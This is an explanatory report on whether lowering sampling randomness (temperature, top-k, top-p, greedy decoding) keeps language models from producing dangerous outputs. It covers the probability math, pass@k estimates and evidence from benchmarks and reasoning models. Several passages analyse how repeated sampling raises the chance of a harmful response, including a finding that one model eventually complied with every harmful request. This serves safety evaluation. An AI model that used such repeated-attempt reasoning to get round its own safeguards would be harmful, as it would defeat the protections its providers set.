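# Does restricting sampling randomness limit dangerous capabilities of language models?

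## How sampling randomness works, and the argument for restricting it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that estimates the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A separate sampling rule uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, usually partly at random, so the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

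The randomness in sampling is adjustable. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Language models can write dangerous material, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Reducing randomness might prevent this, since very unlikely text is often bad. Whether it does depends on how much probability the model assigns to dangerous outputs and on what users can do to get around the setting.

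### From prompt to text

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, a model computes one score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual version includes a number T, the temperature. A token *i* with score $z_i$ then has the probability

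$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *e* is the constant 2.718... and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A smaller T widens the gaps between the scores and so favours the leading tokens; a larger T narrows the gaps and flattens the probabilities. Changing the temperature amounts to raising each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 again.

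Take the prompt "For breakfast she had toast and", and suppose that the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jam | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| butter | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| honey | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the last column shows the limit that the probabilities approach as T shrinks to 0. At that setting, software picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes "honey" between five and six times rarer, but every token keeps some probability at any temperature above 0.

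After the draw, the chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new scores for the next position. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt make up the model's output distribution.

These products become small very quickly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 90%. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. So nearly every particular long response is improbable, including harmless ones. To be useful in a discussion of danger, "low-probability output" has to refer to the combined probability of a whole kind of output,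 such as all the responses that contain a working attack program.

The effect of temperature compounds over a response. Suppose that at each of those 50 steps the leading token has a probability of 90% and one other token has the remaining 10%. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 98.8% at each step, and raises the probability of choosing it at all 50 steps from 0.5% to about 54%.

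### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

Greedy decoding, which is the same as temperature 0, always picks the most likely next token. Top-k and top-p sampling are milder because they still pick at random, but from a smaller set of tokens.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and scales up their probabilities so that they sum to 1. With k = 2 in the breakfast example, "honey" is removed, and the next token is "jam" with 73% probability or "butter" with 27%. With k = 1, top-k is the same as greedy decoding.

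*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. It allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "jam" and "butter" together reach 91%, so "honey" is excluded. With p = 0.6, "jam" alone is enough. The size of the set is meant to change from step to step, because many words could follow "she had toast and" but very few could follow "the United States of". Any fixed k will exclude plausible words in some contexts and allow implausible ones in others.

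Holtzman and colleagues wanted to improve the quality of generated text, not its safety. Working with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, they found that sampling from the model's full probability distribution produced incoherent text, while searching for the most likely text produced bland prose that repeated itself. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, that together receive too much probability. Top-p removes this tail and keeps the variety among the remaining tokens.

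Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, while top-k and top-p set their probability to exactly 0. This difference matters for safety because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a response with probability 0 never appears, no matter how many times someone sends the prompt. Here, "decoding restriction" means any rule imposed on users that lowers or removes sampling randomness, including all of these measures.

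### The likeliest token and the likeliest response

Greedy decoding does not always return the model's most probable response, even when the response takes only two steps to generate.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. After A, there are three possible continuations, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding picks A and then the 40% continuation, a response with a total probability of 24%. The most likely response is B followed by the 90% continuation, with a total probability of 36%, but greedy decoding misses it because B is less likely than A as the first token.

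Lowering the temperature partway does not help here. The most likely response falls from 36% to about 30% at T = 0.5, and at T = 0 it never appears. Sharpening whole responses, by squaring the probability of each one and rescaling, would raise it to 51%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a "common misconception" that the two operations are equivalent. Another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) showed that their results can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) explains that they differ because temperature rescales each next-token choice separately, without accounting for how that choice affects later tokens.

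Finding the single most likely response is usually infeasible, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. That response is also not always useful. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, describes work on machine translation in which an exact search often returned an empty text. It illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though a typical sequence is a fairly even mix of heads and tails.

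A decoding restriction removes unlikely tokens at each step, so whether the model can still give a response depends on how likely each of its tokens is, given the ones before it. A fairly likely response can become impossible because it opens with an unusual word, and a response that the model would rarely give under ordinary sampling can become the only one left.

### Randomness, seeds and restrictions

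A model can be repeatable without being restricted, though people sometimes confuse the two because of how computers produce randomness. A sampling rule gets its random draws from an arithmetic procedure that starts from a number, called the seed, and generates a sequence that looks random. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same draws, and so the same response. In the developer guide from Cohere, which sells access to language models, two requests for a random word with the seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia".

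Changing the seed does not change the probabilities. Across many different seeds at T = 1, "honey" still follows "toast and" about nine times in a hundred. A user who can choose the seed can therefore see the full range of the model's responses by trying many seeds. If a provider fixed one seed for everybody, each prompt would have one response, as under greedy decoding, but that response might be a very unlikely one. A decoding restriction does change the probabilities. It can leave plenty of randomness, as top-p does, and still reduce the probability of some options to zero, so that no seed can produce them.

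Neither a fixed seed nor greedy decoding makes outputs perfectly repeatable in practice. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only a "best effort" at consistency. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that responses at temperature 0 can vary because the load on a server slightly changes the arithmetic. In this report, "sampling randomness" means only randomness introduced on purpose, which excludes this variation.

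### The argument in four premises

A decoding restriction would be attractive if it worked. It requires no retraining, costs almost nothing to run, and applies to every subject at once, including dangers that nobody has thought to list. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous outputs are mostly low-probability outputs, so cutting the unlikely options removes them.
2. Repeated attempts do not bring them back.
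3. Users cannot get variety by another route.
4. The restriction can be enforced where it matters, and it does not add other risks.

If premise 1 is false, the restriction keeps the dangerous responses. If premise 1 is true but premise 2 or 3 is false, the restriction still makes a dangerous output harder to get, though perhaps only by requiring some extra attempts.

Two decent reasons support premise 1. First, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so for many such requests most of the probability should be on refusal rather than compliance. Second, a difficult task can be done wrong in many more ways than it can be done right, so a model near the limit of its ability may succeed only in an occasional lucky draw. Research on text quality lends some support by analogy. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved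 that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could really occur in the kind of text the model imitates. This proof does not by itself show that the same method would exclude dangerous text, because dangerous text can also be good text.

The direct test is to send a model each dangerous request many times at T = 1, count the dangerous responses, and compare them with the greedy response. Low counts and harmless greedy responses would support premise 1, while greedy responses that complete the dangerous task would count against it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that safety tests with a single deterministic run per prompt miss rare but dangerous responses. That kind of finding favours premise 1, because dangerous responses escape such tests only if greedy-style decoding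 rarely produces them.

Premise 2 depends on how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts. A response with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent draws. Under ideal greedy decoding, every attempt gives the same response. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) plotted this contrast for passages that models had memorised from their training data. Repeated prompting recovered more passages under random sampling but not under greedy decoding. Similar curves for dangerous tasks would be good evidence, with a flat line supporting the premise and a rising one counting against it. The curves would also have to cover milder restrictions, because at T = 0.5, "honey" has a probability of only 1.6% but still an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws.

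Premise 3 is about everything a user can change apart from the sampling rule, starting with the prompt. The case for it is that a reworded question may lead to the same answer in other words, and most users will not know which change would help. Researchers could test it by comparing the greedy responses to many versions of a request with repeated random draws from one version, counting how many distinct solutions and how many correct ones each approach finds. Similar results would count against the premise, while a large and lasting gap in favour of random draws would support it.

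Premise 4 depends partly on who applies the sampling rule. Welleck and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, often applies the rule, while users only adjust settings such as the temperature. A provider can withdraw those settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 already ignores them, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it chooses the sampling rule. For example, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running such models, lets users adjust the temperature and several other settings. Evidence on enforcement would therefore include which models are capable of the dangerous tasks and who controls the computers they run on. Testing the clause about other risks would require comparing the same model with and without the restriction, to see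 whether the restricted version refuses less often, makes the same mistake more consistently, or is harder to examine for faults.

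## What it means to limit a capability

A decoding restriction could make a dangerous output impossible, make it less likely on each attempt, or increase the resources needed to get it. People who say a restriction works may mean any of these, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Impossible, rarer or costlier

An output is impossible under a sampling rule if its probability is exactly 0. Greedy decoding rules out every response to a prompt except one, and top-k and top-p rule out any response that needs an excluded token, but a temperature above 0 rules out nothing. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains this with the softmax formula, which balances favouring high-scoring tokens against spreading probability widely. Raising a token's probability slightly above 0 always gains more from the wider spread than it loses in score, so every token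 gets some probability.

A decoding rule can make a response impossible only for a specific prompt. If a user rewords the prompt, the model computes new probabilities, and greedy decoding may return a response it had previously ruled out. In that case, the restriction has made the output harder to get, but not impossible, for a user with time to try other wordings.

An output becomes rarer when its probability per attempt falls but stays above 0. This usually makes it harder to obtain, though sometimes only trivially. A drop from 10% to 1% raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100, which a short program can send in minutes. An output can also become harder to obtain with no change in its probability, for example if a provider limits how many requests each user can send. The added difficulty may deter a casual user but make no difference to a well-funded group.

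A decoding restriction does not change the model's parameters, so it may not limit the model's capabilities at all. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the sampling rule and the temperature as background conditions, not as parts of the model. They compare a model to Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin keeps this skill in a badly lit room, even if he makes mistakes there. On this account, no decoding restriction removes a capability from a model.

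Harding and Sharadin also recognise narrower abilities that belong to a particular deployment. These abilities depend only on the conditions that can vary in that deployment, and on a chatbot's website that is usually just the prompt. A restriction could remove such an ability from a hosted model, but not from an open-weight model run by someone who can change every condition.

### Ability and willingness

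A model may fail to produce a dangerous output because it cannot do the task or because it refuses. Researchers usually call the ability a capability and the tendency to use it a propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that may know how to instruct someone to develop a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. "Willingness" here means the tendency to comply rather than refuse, whether or not a model has wishes.

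According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the same definition. Since it is unclear what trying means for a computer program, Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for it. The model's output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. For example, if a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that refused every such question would fail this test, so its refusals would not be evidence that it cannot add.

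The chance that one attempt produces a working dangerous output is the chance that the model complies, multiplied by the chance that a compliant response works. Two models can therefore have the same overall chance for opposite reasons. Suppose Model A always complies but gets the task right only 2% of the time, while Model B complies only 2% of the time but is then always right. A user who sends the prompt 100 times gets about two working responses from either model. Model B's are easy to spot because the other responses are all refusals. Model A gives 100 answers that may all look plausible, so the user needs a checker, which is anything that tells good attempts from bad ones, such as a test suite, an expert or an experiment. Checking may take almost no effort for a computer program, but it could be the hardest part of making a weapon.

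A new prompt or extra training that stops Model B from refusing would raise its success rate from 2% to 100%, but would do nothing for Model A. This is one reason safety testers try to measure ability separately from refusal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that a model may not display all its abilities under default settings. To find the upper limit of an ability, evaluators may need to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals.

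Measuring a model's capability does not reveal its propensity, or vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so a more capable model is not necessarily more cautious. A decoding restriction can change both capability and propensity, and not always in the same direction.

### The chance of at least one success

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

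$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is never more than kp, where p is the chance of success per attempt. With p = 2%, ten attempts give an 18.3% chance of success, just under the bound of 20%. For 35 attempts the chance is 50.7% and the bound is 70%, and from 50 attempts the bound is at least 100% and therefore useless. For very rare outputs the bound is accurate and easy to apply, and it holds even when the attempts are not independent. If an output has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt, a million attempts have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. A user who wants a 50% chance of seeing a rare output needs about 0.69/p independent attempts.

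A provider has to add up the risk over all its users, whose prompts have different chances of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the chance of at least one dangerous output from n queries as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance for query *i*. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each are 63% likely to produce at least one dangerous output, while a test with a thousand of them would almost certainly find none. A restriction that made the output a hundred times rarer would reduce the expected number in a billion such queries from 1,000 to 10. That is a large improvement, but if a single output could do serious harm, it may not be enough.

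In practice, an evaluator does not know p and has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this formula to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n, that contain no success. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds and k is 5. Half of all groups of five include the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula gives only 41%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. For k above 1, its estimate is too low on average, so a safety test that used it would tend to understate the model's capability. Chen and colleagues collected 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for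 k up to 100.

If every attempt fails, p may still be well above 0. After n failed attempts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to 128 failed attempts, which gives about 2.3%, and treat any task below that as effectively unsolvable. They call a task feasible only if p is at least 12.5%, or an average of one success in eight attempts. Those thresholds may suit a study of how training improves symbolic reasoning, but they are much too lenient for dangerous outputs, because a user with a 2% chance per attempt is more likely than not to succeed within 35 attempts.

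Counting every nonzero probability as an ability would be too broad. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary. It could in principle write anything, including a working attack program. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing any particular 50-token passage is about 1 in 10^235. Success within a realistic number of attempts can also mislead when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts, but the set had only 30 different answers. Guessing could explain that result, and anyone able to check answers could have tried all 30 without a model.

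Dragoi and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the share of tasks on which a model's chance of success reaches a chosen level. For dangerous tasks that level should probably be low, though how low depends on the harm and on whether users have a checker. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be a concern.

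### Easy and hard tasks together

The formula for a single p overstates how quickly success grows with more attempts across a mixture of tasks. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt, an average of 35.8%. The table compares the true average for these three problems with the result of using p = 35.8% for all of them.

| Attempts per problem | True average | Formula with p = 35.8% |
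|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 79.8% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts soon solve the two easier problems, so nearly all remaining failures come from the hardest one. Reaching an average of 99% takes about 700 attempts per problem, while the formula predicts 11.

Larger sets of tasks behave in the same way. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that average success rose steadily, but more and more slowly, with the number of attempts, *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the shape of this curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of failures once most tasks succeed, falls roughly as $ak^{-b}$, where *a* and *b* are constants. This is a power law, so doubling *k* always divides the quantity by the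 same factor. If every task had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the share of failures would fall much faster, shrinking by the same factor with every extra attempt.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests individually and found that each one followed the fast curve. The slow average came from a tail of tasks with extremely low chances of success. They proved that such a tail produces a power law if the number of tasks with a chance near p is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as p approaches 0, and that, under mild conditions, only this kind of tail does. For example, if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of failures after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not show the slow average because every harmful request eventually succeeded against it, leaving no tail of very hard requests.

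An average success rate that rises slowly with more attempts is therefore weak evidence of safety. Some dangerous requests may succeed almost at once while others take thousands of attempts, and an attacker may need only one that succeeds quickly.

A restriction can also change the mixture of success rates across problems without changing the average. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that has a 50% chance on every problem with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. Ideal greedy decoding always gives the same response to a prompt, and that response either works or doesn't, so it pushes any model towards the second pattern. A test that allowed only one attempt per task could miss this change.

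### When the model disfavours the dangerous branch

A decoding restriction looks most effective when a single early choice decides the outcome and the model rarely makes the dangerous choice. Real responses can come close to this. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that developers had trained to forget certain information. In its example, once sampling produced the first token of the forgotten text, the model became much more confident about the tokens that followed.

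Suppose a model's first token leads to a refusal with probability 0.98 and to a complete, working dangerous answer with probability 0.02. The refusal is 49 times as likely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to T raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so it becomes 2,401 at T = 0.5 and about 282 million at T = 0.2.

| Temperature | Chance of the dangerous answer | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
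| 1 | 1 in 50 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,402 | about 1,700 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 282 million | about 200 million |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | never appears |

If each attempt cost one cent, an even chance of sampling the dangerous token at least once would cost 35 cents at T = 1, about $17 at T = 0.5 and about $2 million at T = 0.2. Halving the temperature would therefore hardly hinder a determined user, but lowering it to 0.2 would stop most people who could only repeat the prompt. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 would work even better here than T = 0.2, because the refusal alone has 98% of the probability and the dangerous token would be excluded. With p = 0.99, both tokens would stay.

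### When the model favours the dangerous branch

Now suppose the dangerous answer has a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.4. The chance of the dangerous answer rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and to 88% at T = 0.2. Under greedy decoding it is certain, so the user never needs a second attempt.

Restricting sampling randomness makes a model's likely outputs more likely and its unlikely outputs less likely, whether or not they are dangerous. The effect on a dangerous output therefore depends on where it ranks among the alternatives.

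Greedy decoding picks the most probable branch, even if its probability is below 50%. If the dangerous branch has a probability of 40% and two differently worded refusals have 30% each, the model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, but greedy decoding always picks the dangerous branch. If instead the refusal has 40% and two dangerous branches have 30% each, greedy decoding always refuses. So an evaluator who knows only that a model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1 cannot predict what it will do at temperature 0.

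Tasks with several steps complicate this further, because the model ranks its options separately at each step. Wang and colleagues point out that raising the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing all five from 0.24% to 16.8%. They were describing the effect of training, but lowering the temperature can have a similar effect. If each step has a right option at 70% and a wrong one at 30%, setting T = 0.5 raises overall success from 17% to 43%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%.

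Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 30% at one of the five steps and 70% at the other four. Overall success is 7.2% at T = 1, rises slightly to 7.9% at T = 0.5, then falls to 1.3% at T = 0.2 and to 0 under greedy decoding. A mild restriction would therefore make this task a little easier, and only a severe one would block it.

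## How much ability remains at low temperature in a single attempt

If dangerous outputs are mostly low-probability outputs (premise 1), a model should get worse at difficult tasks as its temperature falls, because successful responses would be among those it stops producing. Most of the evidence comes from harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming exercises. Models rarely refuse these tasks, so the scores mostly reflect ability rather than willingness.

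### Models that answer directly

Early results suggested that temperature hardly matters. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) evaluated nine models on multiple-choice problems from standard tests, using five prompt styles and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Between 0 and 1, temperature had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for any model, prompt style or subject.

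Multiple-choice questions are a forgiving test, though, because the model can word its reasoning in many ways and only has to end up at the right letter. Writing a computer program leaves less room for error, since one wrong token may stop the program from running.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average score of 16 to 128 random samples at T = 1. It used seven sets of tasks, including some with longer answers. The models were GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, and open-weight models with up to 34 billion parameters. Greedy decoding did better on most tasks. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with greedy decoding first and the sampled average second.

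| Model | Programming (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple choice (MMLU-Redux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 83.2 / 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 / 25.9 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 |

The margin was largest in programming, where Llama-3-8B solved almost twice as many problems without randomness as with it. This would be expected if the most probable option at each step is usually right, because random sampling has many chances to pick a wrong one in a long answer. The multiple-choice scores barely changed, consistent with Renze's result.

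The exceptions included Llama-3-8B, which did about three points better with sampling on the multiple-choice questions. On AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, six of the seven main models did better with sampling, by at most 2.4 points. On another set of requests from real users, Llama-3-8B scored 24.1 for coding with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but the two methods were level on creative tasks.

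Song and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at T = 1, which includes the unreliable tail of tokens that Holtzman and colleagues blamed for incoherent text. A less random setting would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, contrary to premise 1, requiring greedy decoding would have made these models more likely to succeed in a typical single attempt at a programming task.

Temperature also seems to have less effect on larger models, which are generally more capable. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older open-weight models on six abilities, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. In causal reasoning, the largest relative swing in a model's score was 146% among models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, 49% among medium-sized models and 19% among models of 40 to 80 billion. These swings include temperatures well above 1,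 where small models deteriorate first, so they provide little evidence about low temperatures in particular.

### Looping in reasoning models

Low temperatures may, however, impair reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature of these models at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), other developers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops.

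A looping model repeats the same text, or the same few steps of an argument, until it reaches its length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

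Every model looped at temperature 0, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, the share of responses that looped ranged from 4% for QwQ-32B to 76% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The larger versions of the DeepSeek model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, looped in 49% and 37% of responses. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. This somewhat supports premise 1, since the most worrying dangerous tasks are presumably hard.

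The loss of accuracy at low temperature varies widely. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 73.3% at T = 0.6 to 61.7% with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, fell much further, from 31.5% to 12.7%. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the larger Qwen3-32B after compressing it to 2 bits per parameter, which saves memory but damages the model. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% at T = 0.6 to 60.6% with greedy decoding, while the share of responses containing loops rose from 18.0% to 28.8%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on just 60 questions and found that it scored 97.2% at T = 0.6 and 95.0% with greedy decoding.

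Greedy decoding lowered these models' scores by between 2 and 19 percentage points. That would matter to a company choosing its settings, but all of these models except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept more than four-fifths of their score.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. As temperature rose, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:20b did worse when it reasoned little and better when it reasoned at more length. Differences between models can't explain this contrast, because both results come from the same model. Temperature hardly affected the performance of two of Google's Gemma 4 models.

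### Why low temperature causes loops

Suppose a model is partway through a proof and can either take the correct next step or restate something it has already written. In its training examples, the correct step came next 70% of the time and a restatement 30%. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would take the correct step under greedy decoding.

But the correct step differs from problem to problem. If the model cannot distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, the best it can learn to do is split the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely single option, even though the model is still more than twice as likely to move on as to restate. Greedy decoding therefore picks the restatement repeatedly, which leaves the model about where it was. At T = 1, the model would soon sample one of the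 five steps.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and they reproduced it in a small model that they trained from scratch. The model had to get from a start to a goal through a junction with five exits, and its training examples included frequent returns to the start. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, below the 20% expected from guessing. When they added training examples that explored wrong exits before finding the right one, greedy accuracy was still near 0, but accuracy at T = 1 was about 72%.

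Loops can also arise when the task has nothing hard to learn. In another version, all five exits were equally good guesses, and the model only had to keep trying until it found the goal. Its learned probabilities were slightly uneven, and the most likely exit stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same one or two exits and reached the goal 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time.

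When a reasoning model starts to loop, its next-token probabilities look fairly normal, but with each repeat, another becomes more likely. A little randomness can therefore prevent a loop more easily than it can end one. Pipis and colleagues suggest that repetitive text in the training data may be one reason the probability of repeating grows.

### How reinforcement learning concentrates probability

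Reinforcement learning pulls the other way, towards making the greedy response a good one. In the version that developers use for mathematics and programming, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a common method, GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt an "advantage",

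$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose both correct attempts used the same approach, and a different correct approach has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt. The rare approach will be missing from about 92% of groups of eight, so most rounds of training reward only the common one. As the common approach becomes more likely, it fills more of each group and gets more of the reward. Once all eight attempts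 succeed, none is better than average, so every advantage is 0 and training does nothing to make the rare approach more likely again.

Many studies have observed this result. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) quickly concentrate their probability on a narrow set of successful solution paths. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that RLVR mostly amplifies behaviour the model already had, and that it may cut off some correct solutions even as it raises single-attempt accuracy.

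Researchers usually measure this concentration by entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method brought entropy close to 0 a quarter of the way through training, but the model still solved some mathematics problems under greedy decoding. According to the paper, falling entropy is ambiguous because training may have removed errors, needless variation in wording, or useful alternative solutions.

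Greedy and sampled results differ less when the model concentrates probability on one token at each step. If the leading token had a probability of 99.9% at each step of a 1,000-token response, about 37% of responses at T = 1 would be identical to the greedy one, and most of the others would depart from it at only one or two steps. Restricting decoding would then remove little. The losses would include rare alternative solutions, whose value depends mainly on how many attempts a user makes.

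Training can also move an ability into the greedy response. In *Beyond Sharpening*, GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a standard mathematics test from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps. Another method did equally well by updating only about 40 tokens per step, at points where the solution could go different ways. Of the answers it corrected, 38% changed course in the first tenth of the response, mostly because the model no longer began by repeating the problem. The untrained model's low score at temperature 0 was therefore a poor guide to its mathematical ability after 25 steps of training.

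Premise 1 therefore looks weakest for skills that developers train in this way. Programming is one of them, and it overlaps heavily with hacking.

### Newer models

Differences between low and high temperature are also mostly small in recent tests. *ClosureBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a set of facts is complete enough to justify a conclusion. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than one point for four models. But on the questions that tested this skill most directly, two DeepSeek models scored about 10 and 16 points lower at temperature 1.

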